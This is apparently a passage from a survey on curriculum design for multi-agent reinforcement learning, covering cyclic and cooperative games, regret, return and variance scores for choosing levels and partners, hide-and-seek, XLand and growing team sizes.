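Few games are purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game between two agents is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. The cyclic part can be enormous. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) shows that Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each beats the one before it and the first beats the last. Each player can pass at least 1,000 bits of information to the other through its moves while both can still win, so two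 strategies can identify themselves to each other before one loses on purpose. Deciding in advance which strategy loses to which produces the cycle.

No sensible player would use these strategies, so we can learn little from the result about expert play. Czarnecki and colleagues expect cycles to be most common at intermediate skill levels and rarer among the strongest strategies, a structure they compare to a spinning top. Their analysis of nine real games supports this. A learning agent, however, has to pass through the intermediate levels. *JiangJun* (2023) found non-transitive results in Xiangqi (Chinese chess), both among successive self-play agents and in more than 10,000 games from an online platform.

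### Cooperative games can settle too early

In a cooperative game, self-play tends to have the opposite problem. Suppose two agents choose a left or a right door at the same moment, and both receive a reward of 1 if they choose the same door and 0 otherwise. If the student goes left with probability q, so does its copy. The average reward is then q for going left and 1 − q for going right. Once chance lifts q above 0.5, going left has the higher average reward, and learning raises q further until both always go left and the self-play score is 1.0.

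A second training run is just as likely to settle on the right door. Two agents from separate runs therefore choose the same door half the time, and the average cross-play score is 0.5.

By then, the student no longer meets a partner that goes right, so it cannot learn how to respond to one. Jha and colleagues contrast this with zero-sum games, where an agent earns more by exploiting its copy and so keeps creating new problems for it. In their Dual Destination game, which also has two equally good solutions, self-play agents coordinated badly with partners trained in other runs.

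The teacher cannot detect the problem from self-play either. The student always succeeds with its copy, so regret and learnability are both 0. A teacher using either score would drop the level as mastered, although the student fails with half of its possible partners.

More options make the mismatch between separately trained agents worse. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) uses a game with ten levers in which two players get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1. If separate runs spread evenly over these nine, agents from different runs match one time in nine, for an average cross-play score of about 0.11. An agent that chose the tenth lever because it is the only one with a different reward would score 0.9 with any partner that reasoned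 the same way.

The method in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) leads agents to this choice by randomly relabelling equivalent options, so that an agent cannot learn to favour one of the nine. It also raised cross-play scores in the card game Hanabi. But ordinary self-play is still widely used, and *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) reports that self-play often produces arbitrary conventions.

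### The number of combinations

If difficulty depends on the pair, a thorough teacher has to test pairs. The following count uses two settings from Samvelyan and colleagues' experiments. The first is the size of PLR's store. The second is how often their fictitious self-play baseline, which trains against all earlier versions of the student, saves a copy, and this determines how many copies accumulate. The ten episodes per score are an assumption, and nobody ran this exhaustive search.

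| | LaserTag | Car racing |
|---|---|---|
| Levels in the store | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Copies by the end of training | 5 | 11 |
| Episodes to score the levels alone | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Episodes to score every pair | 200,000 | 880,000 |

Because the student keeps learning, the teacher has to repeat its scoring. If it rescores every pairing of level and stored copy each time it adds a copy, LaserTag needs 40,000 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 600,000 episodes, compared with 200,000 for five passes over the levels alone. Games with more players need even more episodes. Five stored policies can form 35 different groups of three co-players, with repeats allowed, even if their positions don't matter. Scoring each group once in every LaserTag level would take 1.4 million episodes.

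In practice, teachers avoid most of this extra computation by taking scores from episodes the student plays anyway. Koprulu and colleagues report that updating the curriculum took only about 1% of their training time. But a pair of co-player and level has no score until it comes up in training, so the teacher can miss a rare but difficult pair. In the table of three co-players and four levels, a teacher drawing pairs at random needs about 27 draws for a 90% chance of trying the pair with a regret of 0.6.

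The co-players also need training. Jha and colleagues note that population methods for cooperative games usually train a sizable set of partners for each task. Repeating this for every new kitchen would multiply the training runs as well as the tests.

### Guarantees for two players do not cover three

Dennis and colleagues proved their minimax-regret guarantee for an equilibrium between one student and one teacher. The guarantee can fail when a second learner joins the student, even in a game with one level. Suppose two cooks must choose the same recipe. They receive a reward of 1 if both choose recipe A, 0.5 if both choose recipe B, and 0 if their choices differ. If both have settled on B, neither gains by switching alone, and the teacher has no other level to offer. This is a Nash equilibrium, but the pair's regret is 0.5. A single student controlling both cooks would switch them both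 to A, reducing the regret to 0.

When two cooks share a reward and a teacher gains whatever they lose, the three form an adversarial team game. In a two-player zero-sum game, known algorithms find an equilibrium in time that grows polynomially with the size of the game. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) shows that with two players against one, the problem is complete for the class CLS (continuous local search). This means it is as hard as any problem in CLS, and CLS-complete problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm.

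This difficulty appears when the solution has to be very precise, and earlier work gives efficient methods for rougher approximations. A more practical concern is that an equilibrium can be much worse for the team than the best one available, as with recipe B. Finding the team's best equilibrium is NP-hard.

When the co-player is an opponent instead of a teammate, its incentives differ from the teacher's. The opponent gains what the student loses, while the teacher gains the student's regret. An unbeatable opponent, for example, gives the student a low return but no regret. The three rewards therefore do not sum to a constant, so arguments about two-player zero-sum games no longer apply directly. Samvelyan and colleagues address this by having the teacher choose the level and the co-player together to maximise regret. They prove that the resulting student is robust, but again only if training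 reaches equilibrium.

General theory offers little assurance that co-adapting agents will reach a Nash equilibrium. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that in some games no learning dynamics, in continuous or discrete time, always converge to one. According to *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), nobody has found a computationally practical learning rule that is guaranteed to reach one in every game from every starting point. Learning may still converge in a particular game, but someone has to prove it for that game or observe it in experiments.

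The convergence proof by Monette and colleagues assumes that a level's score is a fixed function of the student's policy. It therefore does not cover training with a learning co-player, which changes the scores independently of both student and teacher. Extending the proof would require at least assumptions about the co-player's learning speed and objective.

### What a frozen population fixes

A common response is to train against a frozen population, a set of stored policies whose weights no longer change. Each co-player then counts as part of the level and no longer makes scores outdated, provided the teacher keeps a separate list of levels for each co-player, as Samvelyan and colleagues do. In the game of tag, levels would be scored separately for the charging opponent and the ambushing opponent. Both sets of scores would still become outdated as the student learns.

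Frozen opponents also reduce cycling, because a student that forgets how to beat an old version meets it again. Balduzzi and colleagues tested this in two highly cyclic games about dividing limited resources, where methods that trained against a population did far better than self-play. But the population has to be varied enough. In rock-paper-scissors, if it contains only rock and paper in equal shares, the best response is paper, which loses to scissors. With all three moves in equal shares, every policy averages 0 and the student has no reason to keep switching. The student may still always play rock, which paper beats, even though no policy can beat the equal mixture on average.

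Czarnecki and colleagues calculated how large a population is sufficient in games whose strategies divide into layers of skill, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. If each newcomer must beat all current members, training converges once the population is at least as large as the lowest layer its members occupy. A layer containing the cycle of 2^1000 Go strategies would need an impossibly large population, so in such games training can succeed only if it avoids most of these strategies.

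Freezing partners does not by itself solve the problem of conventions. If the student always goes left, so will every copy stored after it settled on that convention, and the cross-play score stays at 0.5. Partners from separate runs would include some that go right, but this helps only if the student can see what its partner is doing before it chooses. If both must choose at the same time, no policy can average more than 0.5 against an even mix of the two conventions. Freezing doesn't help the cooks with the poor recipe either. If the frozen partner always makes recipe B, B is the best response, so the student's regret is 0 and it has no incentive to change.

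The dependence on pairs also remains, and the search grows with every stored policy. If the list of levels and frozen co-players is fixed, the game again has one student and one teacher, and a convergence proof like Monette and colleagues' could apply. But most methods keep adding new versions of the student, and each addition changes the game. Samvelyan and colleagues leave open under what conditions this longer process would converge.

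## Scoring an environment when the outcome depends on others

Freezing the co-players means a level's score changes only when the student does, but the teacher still has to choose how to score levels. When a single agent earns a low return, either the level is hard or the agent has something to learn. With a partner in the level, the partner may also be the cause, and the common scores differ in how they account for this.

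### Two meanings of regret

With a co-player present, the "best possible" return in the definition of regret can mean the most that any policy could earn with this co-player, whose behaviour stays as it is. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, call the resulting shortfall cooperative regret. With BR(π_-i) for the best response to the co-player, it is

Best-response regret = V^θ(BR(π_-i), π_-i) − V^θ(π, π_-i)

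"Best possible" can also mean the most that the whole team could earn if the partner's policy could change too:

Team regret = [max over π′, π′_-i of V^θ(π′, π′_-i)] − V^θ(π, π_-i)

Team regret is never the smaller of the two. The difference is the return the team loses because of the partner's behaviour, and the student cannot recover it by playing better.

The table applies both definitions to three kitchens in which the partner never moves. The returns are invented, with 20 points per soup.

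| Kitchen | Best team | Best response | Student | Best-response regret | Team regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 200 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Counter Circuit | 140 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 120 |
| Forced Coordination | 160 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 160 |

A teacher that maximises best-response regret chooses Counter Circuit, where the student could deliver three more soups by learning to work around its partner. A teacher that maximises team regret chooses Forced Coordination, where the student can't deliver any soup, whatever it does.

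Team regret is still useful when both policies are learning. The two cooks who settled on the poorer recipe, for example, have a best-response regret of 0 but a team regret of 0.5. The right reference point is therefore the best response if the partner is frozen and the best team if the pair trains together.

Best-response regret has its own weakness, because the best response is chosen for one particular partner and the student may not know which partner it has. Wang and colleagues point out that if both agents must choose at the same time, as in the game with two doors, no single policy can be a best response to partners with opposite habits, so some regret always remains.

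Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) propose an algorithm called ReMiDi as a remedy for such irreducible regret in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. ReMiDi first trains the student on the levels with the highest regret. Once this regret stops falling, it fixes the student's behaviour in every situation that can arise in those levels and starts again with the remaining levels. They developed it for a single agent, but it might also help with clashing conventions, provided the student can tell the cases with irreducible regret from the others.

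Wang and colleagues also measure regret from states in the middle of an episode, because a student can have high regret over a whole episode and still learn nothing from most of it. They imagine a robot chef that cooks well but stops for the rest of the episode if its partner comes too close. The best response to this robot is to keep away, which earns a high return, so a student that comes too close has high regret. After the robot stops, however, nothing the student does makes any difference.

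Finally, measuring regret requires finding the best response, which usually means training another agent for each pair of level and partner. The result is only an estimate. In *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates, some agents earned more than the supposed best response, which would make their regret negative.

### Choosing the lowest return

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha et al., 2025) chooses the levels and partners with the lowest return instead of estimating regret. The paper argues that regret suits zero-sum games, but that in a cooperative game the shared return directly measures how well the pair coordinates. This argument is weaker against best-response regret, which compares how well the student coordinates with a partner to the best coordination possible with that partner.

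The experiment started with 6,000 random kitchens of 7 × 5 cells. Duplicates were removed, and a path-finding algorithm checked that an agent could reach the pots, dispensers and serving areas. The partners were up to eight frozen earlier versions of the student. For each partner, the teacher stored the 1,000 kitchens with the lowest returns. It favoured the partner whose stored kitchens included the lowest return overall, then favoured that partner's lowest-return kitchens.

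You et al. trained each method with three random seeds and tested it in five unseen kitchens, ranging from easy to hard, alongside a program adjusted to imitate human players. You et al.'s method scored higher in all five kitchens than domain randomisation, robust PLR and Samvelyan et al.'s method. In a study with 20 people, it did best in every kitchen except the hardest.

They also compared return with regret directly. Both their own method and robust PLR did better in all five kitchens when scoring levels by return. The comparison used only three seeds, but a larger concern is that it estimated regret by positive value loss, which is based on how far the student exceeds its critic's predictions. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that in a robot-navigation task this estimate often gave high scores to levels the student had already mastered. The kitchens that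 You and colleagues stored fit that finding. The share of easy kitchens grew during training under the regret estimate, while the share of very hard ones grew under lowest return. The experiment is good evidence against this estimate, but it doesn't show how lowest return would compare with true best-response regret.

Another experiment by Rutherford and colleagues helps explain why the method worked. When they allowed only solvable levels, scoring them by the student's failure rate, 1 − p, did about as well as their own method, sampling for learnability. Without that restriction, the score did poorly because it favoured unsolvable levels. When every attempt either succeeds or fails, choosing the highest failure rate is the same as choosing the lowest return, and the path check by You and colleagues serves the same purpose as the restriction.

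However, the path check covers only the kitchen. The Forced Coordination kitchen is solvable, but with a partner who never moves, the return is always 0, so the teacher will keep choosing that pair. Some partners in the experiment may have been almost as unhelpful, since the first frozen copy joined after only 375 episodes. You et al. acknowledge that their rule can pick pairs too hard to learn from, and plan to try choosing pairs by learnability instead.

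The rule can pick the wrong pair even when that pair isn't hopeless. Suppose a slow partner limits the best response to 20 points, which the student already earns. With another partner, the student earns 60 of a possible 140. The teacher chooses the slow partner, although the student can improve only with the other one.

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) states that minimising return is reasonable if, with every set of partners, at least two policies earn different returns. This condition rules out the motionless partner in Forced Coordination. It allows the slow partner, because with that partner a student that did nothing would earn 0 instead of 20.

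Their results nonetheless support the position of You and colleagues. In two cooking levels, they trained one policy with the partners for which its reward was lowest and another with those for which its regret was highest. They tested both, along with a third policy that had trained equally often with every partner, on partners from a separate training run.

| Training partners chosen by | Average return | Return with the worst partners |
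|---|---|---|
| Lowest return | 195.7 | 66.0 |
| Highest regret | 172.2 | 65.1 |
| Equal probability | 151.4 | 33.6 |

Villin and colleagues suspect that regret did worse because their estimates of the best responses were too rough. Avoiding such estimates is the strongest practical reason for using return, which the teacher can measure without training another agent. If all the partners are competent, a low return also usually means that the pair failed to coordinate.

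Wang et al. tested a teacher that trains new partners to minimise the student's return. It did better than every other method in Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen in which each cook can work almost independently. It did worst in Forced Coordination and in a foraging game, where the agents need each other. Villin et al. and You et al. chose only among partners that had trained to earn rewards in the game, whereas this teacher could create partners that do not help. Selecting for the lowest return therefore seems to work only if something else ensures that the partners are competent.

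### Return variance and unreliable partners

Learnability, p(1 − p), avoids both certain failure and certain success. Rutherford and colleagues restrict it to deterministic levels where each attempt either succeeds or fails, and suggest using the variance of returns elsewhere. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, do this for Overcooked, where a pair can deliver any number of soups. The student plays ten episodes with each candidate partner, and the score is

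Variance = average of (R − mean return)²

The variance of the returns is highest when half are 0 and half are the maximum, which corresponds to p = 0.5. But it also depends on the maximum return a kitchen allows. If a student earns 0 half the time and 40 the other half, the variance is 400. If the 40 is replaced by 200, the variance is 10,000, even though the student succeeds just as often. Ruhdorfer and colleagues therefore divide the variance by the square of the mean return when they score combinations of level and partner, which gives 1 in both kitchens.

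The division also changes which levels score highest. When returns are 0 or 1, the scale-free score is

p(1 − p) / p² = (1 − p) / p

The scale-free score equals 1 at p = 0.5, 9 at p = 0.1 and 99 at p = 0.01, and is undefined if every attempt fails. With ten attempts, it is highest for a pair that delivers soup in only one. Because it is highest for pairs that barely succeed, the score is closer to lowest return than to learnability.

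Ruhdorfer and colleagues compared plain variance with three other scores for choosing partners in fixed kitchens. Variance matched or beat each of them, but the differences were small. When they instead drew partners at random, the average return fell only from 94.4 to 90.0, with standard deviations of 8.1 and 11.0. The range of available partners seems to have mattered more than how they were chosen.

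An unreliable partner can also make variance high when the student has nothing left to learn. Suppose that in each episode of Forced Coordination, the partner is equally likely to work or stand still throughout. The student already plays perfectly and delivers soup whenever the partner works. It therefore succeeds half the time, which gives learnability its maximum value of 0.25.

Rutherford and colleagues justify p(1 − p) as the chance of a useful success, p, multiplied by the room for improvement, 1 − p. With this partner, no policy can succeed more than half the time, so when p is 0.5 the room for improvement is 0, although 1 − p gives 0.5.

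The variance of successes can be split into two parts. Let P be the student's success rate for a given behaviour of the partner, μ the average of P over all behaviours and τ² its variance. Then

μ(1 − μ) = average of P(1 − P) + τ²

In the example, P is 1 when the partner works and 0 when it doesn't, so the first term is 0 and the whole score of 0.25 comes from τ². *Goldilocks RL* (2026) describes a similar problem in choosing questions for training reasoning models. A question with a predicted success rate near one half may not actually have that rate, because the prediction may pool easy and hard questions.

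If the teacher can control the partner's coin flip, it can repeat each episode with the same partner behaviour. The student then always succeeds or always fails, and the score is correctly 0. But the score can also be 0 when the student still has something to learn. A student that works well with clockwise partners and fails with anticlockwise ones also has success rates of 1 and 0, so it scores 0 with each, even though it could learn to work with both.

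The next table compares the scores when success earns 1 and failure earns 0. In the last row, the partner chooses the left or right door at random. The student has to choose the same door without seeing the partner's choice, so it guesses. For this row, best-response regret treats a partner that goes left and a partner that goes right as two separate co-players.

| Situation | Average return | Variance | Best-response regret | Team regret | Can the student improve? |
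|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable partner, student succeeds half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Partner works half the time, student plays perfectly | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| Partner never works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Partner's door is hidden, student guesses | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |

All four scores are the same in the first and last rows, although the student can improve only in the first. A teacher could tell the two situations apart by training the student in both and seeing where its return rises. Rutherford and colleagues note that early curriculum methods chose levels by the student's improvement. However, measuring improvement takes repeated tests, and if the co-player is also learning, the student's return can rise without any progress by the student.

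### How a curriculum can bias the student's beliefs

Even when a score selects useful levels, the student can learn the wrong behavior if the selection changes how often it meets a hidden condition. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, studied conditions that the student can't determine from what it has observed. When the student has to act without knowing the condition, the best action depends on how common each condition is, which the student learns from its training levels.

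In one task, an agent passes through up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit earns a reward, and the agent cannot see which. The apple is correct in 70% of levels and earns 3, while the banana is correct in 30% and earns 10. Always choosing the apple therefore earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, and always choosing the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3. But if a curriculum raised the share of apple levels to 80%, the apple would earn 2.4 on average and the banana 2. The agent would then learn to choose the apple, which earns 30% less than the banana in the real task.

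In the experiment, robust PLR kept changing which fruit was usually correct, and its students did worse than those trained with domain randomisation. Jiang and colleagues fixed this by keeping the apple correct 70% of the time and letting the curriculum change only the rooms.

Fixing the frequencies is less useful when the student needs practice with the rare condition. In a driving game with invisible ice, Jiang and colleagues let the curriculum choose icy tracks but used a method called SAMPLR to correct what the student learnt from them. At each step, SAMPLR calculates how likely ice is from the student's experience so far and the true frequency of ice. It resamples the hidden ice from these probabilities, simulates the student's action in a second copy of the game and trains the student on the result. The table gives average returns on tracks copied from Formula One circuits.

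| Training method | True frequency of ice | Ice on 40% of the track |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 581 | 95 |
| Robust PLR | 543 | 43 |
| Robust PLR with ice at its true frequency | 618 | 75 |
| SAMPLR | 616 | 195 |

Here, uncorrected PLR showed the student less ice than random sampling did. Jiang and colleagues think this happened because ice-free tracks allow higher returns and therefore more regret. One might have expected the opposite problem, with the curriculum showing too much ice and making the student too cautious.

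A partner's type can also be a hidden condition, so a curriculum over partners could cause the same bias. This is an inference, since the experiments had no co-players. Suppose a cook must decide at the start whether to work alone, which earns 60, or to pass onions to its partner, which earns 140 with a helpful partner and 0 with an idle one. If 10% of real partners are idle, passing earns 126 on average. If the teacher raises the share of idle partners to 60% because they are useful for training, passing earns only 56 on average during training. The student then learns to work alone, which earns less than half of what passing would earn with real partners.

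Jiang and colleagues describe SAMPLR as an adaptation of off-belief learning, a method for cooperative agents that also trains on outcomes simulated under an assumption about how co-players chose their past actions. But correcting a curriculum over partners would require knowing how common each type of partner is. Designers may know how common ice is from weather records, but they seldom have this information about human partners.

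The bias should matter less if partners soon reveal their type. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), the agent compares its partner's actions with the predictions of several known strategies and gives more weight to those that predict well. Once it has identified the partner's strategy, how often each strategy appeared in training no longer affects its choice. Those frequencies still affect its first moves, so this method doesn't remove the bias in games where players choose only once and simultaneously.

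### Scoring when interests conflict

In a mixed-motive game, a designer also has to decide whose return to score. Villin and colleagues used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Both earn 4 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. The game lasted three rounds with each of nine partners, including one that always defects.

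The teacher that minimised return settled on a partner from which the student can earn at most 3, by defecting every time. The student therefore learnt mostly to defect, and because it no longer met cooperative partners, it never learnt how to respond to them. Its worst return over the nine partners was 3, compared with 2.26 for a student trained to minimise its largest regret, but its largest regret was 9, compared with 3.79 for the other student.

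Another difficulty is that regret depends on whose return is counted. With a partner who always cooperates, a cooperating student earns 12 over three rounds but could earn 15 by defecting. Its own regret is therefore 3, and a teacher that maximises this regret will train it to exploit the partner. If the score uses the players' combined return, the cooperating pair already earns the maximum of 24, so regret is 0 and the teacher has no reason to choose this partner.

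The student's choices can also change what its partner does later. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the student's previous move. A student that always defects earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. If we hold the partner's three moves fixed, no other choice would have earned more, so regret appears to be 0. But a student that always cooperated would have earned 12, because the partner would have kept cooperating. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) uses "external regret" for the measure that holds the partner's moves fixed and "adaptive regret" for the one that includes its reactions. A teacher that estimates regret from recorded games, without letting the partner respond again, would miss the 5 points this student lost by defecting.

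Samvelyan and colleagues do not have to choose whose return to score, because their method and its guarantee cover only two-player zero-sum games. In these games the players' combined return is constant, so only the student's own return is left to score.

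## Randomised worlds, task filters and growing teams

Designers can vary training without estimating regret. The simplest way is to generate levels at random and let improving co-players raise the difficulty. Designers can also discard levels that fail a few simple tests, or start with a small team and enlarge it in stages.

### Hide-and-seek in random rooms

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. Each level had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed rooms and walls. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. An episode lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move during the first 40%. At each later step, the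 hiders received a reward of 1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, while the seekers received the opposite. No reward depended on the boxes or ramps.

The agents learned by self-play, and the rules for generating levels never changed. This was domain randomisation, so any increase in difficulty had to come from the opponents. Six strategies appeared in turn:

1. Seekers chased, and hiders ran away.
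2. After about 25 million episodes, hiders built shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them.
3. After another 75 million, seekers pushed ramps up to the shelters and jumped in.
4. About 10 million episodes later, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building.
5. After 380 million episodes in total, seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and rode the box to the shelter. The simulation allowed this because an agent could propel itself, and the box it was holding, even with its feet off the ground.
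6. Hiders began to lock every box before building.

The agents developed each strategy in response to the one before, but they did not cycle through the same strategies as they would in rock-paper-scissors. The hiders' final strategy still included the shelter and the locked ramps.

Baker and colleagues also trained agents with less variety. The starting positions were random in all of these runs:

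| Walls | Agents per team | Boxes | Strategies reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | 6 |
| Random | 1 | 7, fixed shapes | 6 |
| None | 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | 4 |
| None | 1 | 3–9, random shapes | 2 |
| None | 1 | 7, fixed shapes | 2 |

Baker and colleagues conclude that randomisation helps new strategies emerge. However, the runs without random walls had no walls at all, which also makes shelters harder to build. Agents still went through the first four stages in a simpler version where the interior walls were fixed and only the doors changed position, so having walls may have mattered as much as randomising them.

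To test whether the hide-and-seek agents had learnt anything more widely useful, Baker and colleagues retrained them on five single-agent tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared the results with those of agents that started from scratch and agents that had trained by seeking out rarely visited states. The hide-and-seek agents learnt faster and scored higher on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. But they learnt to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than the agents that started from scratch, and finished no better. They also did slightly worse than the exploring agents at counting boxes that had disappeared behind walls.

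The shelter result is surprising because these agents had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes. On both construction tasks, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as those from later stages. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network's skills were too entangled to reuse separately. A long series of inventive strategies in one game is therefore weak evidence of general ability.

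### Random games in XLand

Hide-and-seek varied the rooms but kept the same rules. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) generated the rules too. Each task in its simulation, XLand, combined a world, a game and a set of co-players.

A generator made each world by arranging floor tiles and ramps on a grid so that the playable areas connected, then adding objects and players. Worlds of 9 × 9 tiles alone have more than 10^16 possible layouts. In each game, every player had a goal made up of simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere, standing near a yellow pyramid or seeing the opponent, and knew only its own goal. A player earned a reward of 1 for every time step in which its goal was true, up to 900 per episode. A game was cooperative if two players had the same goal and competitive if they had opposite goals. With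 about 200 conditions, there were more than 10^37 possible two-player games.

The co-players were frozen policies. At first there were only two, one that never moved and one that acted at random. Training ran for five generations, and the best agent of each generation joined the population for the next. Each new generation also began by imitating the best agent of the previous one.

### Three tests for a training task

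Most randomly generated tasks were too easy or too hard to be useful. Stooke and colleagues therefore had the student and a policy that acted at random each play ten episodes of every candidate task. The student trained on the task only if it passed three tests, shown here with the example thresholds that they give:

1. The student doesn't already do well: it scores above 450 in fewer than 10% of episodes.
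2. The student can do something useful: it beats the random policy by more than 2 points in over 90% of episodes.
3. The task needs some skill: the random policy averages less than 5.

With ten episodes, a task passes the first test only if no score is above 450, and the second only if the student beats the random policy in every episode. The table below applies these thresholds to four invented tasks.

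| Task | Random policy's average | Student's ten returns | Use for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere beside the player | 60 | All above 800 | No |
| Sphere behind a maze | 0 | Between 30 and 200 | Yes |
| Sphere on a high platform | 0 | 0 in five, 100 in five | No |
| Partner's slowness limits the return to 20 | 0 | All 20 | Yes |

The filter rejects the high platform, although that task has the highest possible learnability, and accepts the slow partner, although the student can't do any better there. Because the filter doesn't use regret, it works without knowing the best possible return, but it also can't detect when the student has reached it.

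Fixed thresholds might also suit a beginner but hold back a stronger agent. Stooke and colleagues adjusted them with population-based training, in which several agents learn in parallel with different settings. Periodically, the training process replaces a worse agent's network and settings with those of a better one, then slightly changes the copied settings. In XLand, these settings were the five thresholds, the learning rate and one other parameter of the learning algorithm.

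To decide which agent was better, Stooke and colleagues used neither the average return nor the worst one. From the third generation on, they divided each agent's score in a game by an estimate of the best achievable score, then compared agents at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles. An agent replaced another only if it did at least as well at all three and better at one. (A 10th percentile of 0.8 means that the agent reaches at least 80% of the reference score in nine games out of ten.)

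Removing the task filter lowered the score at the 10th percentile by about 65%, whereas replacing population-based training with eight agents on fixed settings lowered it by about 20%. From the third generation on, the filter selected stronger co-players, more competitive games and goals with fewer ways to succeed. Nobody programmed this progression, though part of it was possible only because each generation added a stronger co-player to the population.

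### Held-out tasks and failures

The main test consisted of 1,678 unseen combinations of world and game, each played with seven co-players, making 11,746 tasks. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of them, and Stooke and colleagues found that the rest were impossible even for a human. Its score was 82% of the reference at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median. The reference score came from earlier agents, so a score above 100% doesn't mean the agent played perfectly.

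Stooke and colleagues also designed 42 tasks by hand. The agent could play hide-and-seek and a version of Capture the Flag without having trained on either. In one world with no ramp to the upper floor, it made one from a loose slab. But it failed when it had to build several ramps, and when it had to build one across a chasm, it fell in and could not get out. To keep the training worlds playable, a rule had stopped the generator from producing places a player could not escape, so the agent had not learned about traps.

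In another task the agent failed, it had to get its co-player onto a particular floor, and the co-player's goal was to stay close to the agent. Walking to that floor would have been enough, but the agent could not see the co-player's goal and did not experiment to discover it. After another 100 million steps of training, which took about half an hour, it succeeded in an easy version of this task. On a selection of the hand-designed tasks, this extra training raised the average return from 39% to 77% of the 900-point maximum. Agents trained from scratch for the same time averaged 9%.

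Samvelyan and colleagues later used regret to choose the opponent and the level together. XLand's games had at most three players, and larger teams raise a separate problem.

### Why team size is not an ordinary parameter

In single-agent design, the designer can change a level's walls or moving obstacles, but there is only one policy to train. In a multi-agent game, the designer can also change the number of learning agents, n. In the UPOSG, n is separate from θ because changing it alters the form of the problem. For example, if each agent has six actions, as in Overcooked, two agents have 36 joint actions, four have 1,296 and 24 have almost 5 × 10^18.

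An ordinary network also expects a fixed number of inputs. Methods that vary team size often use attention, which combines information about any number of other agents into a weighted average of fixed length. A policy can then run in a larger team than it trained in, though it may not play well there. Baker and colleagues trained a policy that used attention with at most three hiders, then tested it with four to six. The hiders' reward fell only gradually.

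A skill learned in a small team can fail in a large one. If the team earns a reward only when every agent reaches its own target, and each does so independently 95% of the time, a team of four succeeds in 81% of attempts, a team of 24 in 29% and a team of 100 in 0.6%. The division of labour can also break down. Three agents may learn to go to three different places, but if each is copied to make a team of six, each copy may head for the same place as its original and collide with it.

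Long, Zhou and colleagues (2020) give a more general reason in *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Training rewards agents for doing well at the current team size, so the best agents in a small team may not adapt best to a larger one.

### Doubling the team

Their Evolutionary Population Curriculum therefore keeps several groups of agents and selects among them each time the team grows. One of its test games has sheep that eat grass and slower wolves that eat sheep. Training proceeds as follows:

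1. Two separate groups, each with three sheep and two wolves, train for 100,000 episodes.
2. The algorithm combines the sheep from groups A and B into three larger flocks, AA, AB and BB, copying agents where necessary. It does the same with the wolves. Pairing every flock with every pack gives nine games, each with six sheep and four wolves.
3. Agents in all nine games train for another 50,000 episodes, during which the copies develop different policies.
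4. Each flock plays against randomly chosen packs, and each pack against randomly chosen flocks. The two flocks and two packs with the highest average rewards go on to the next stage.
5. The process repeats with 12 sheep and 8 wolves, then with 24 and 16.

Selection happens after the agents have trained at the new size, so it favours those that adapted well to the latest doubling. Those agents may not adapt well to the next one.

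At the first doubling, copying the agents without selection worked about as well as training the larger team from scratch. The advantage of copying grew with the number of agents, and the full method did better still. With 24 sheep and 16 wolves, sheep trained by the full method earned ten times as much reward as the best sheep trained without a curriculum. Both faced wolves from the full method, which may have favoured the full method's sheep because they had trained against similar wolves. But the full method also did best at every size in a cooperative game with no opponents to bias the result.

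### Gradual changes in size and difficulty

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems*, made the change of team size gradual. If q_n is the distribution of training tasks for n agents, the student trains on the mixture

p = z q_n + (1 − z) q_2n

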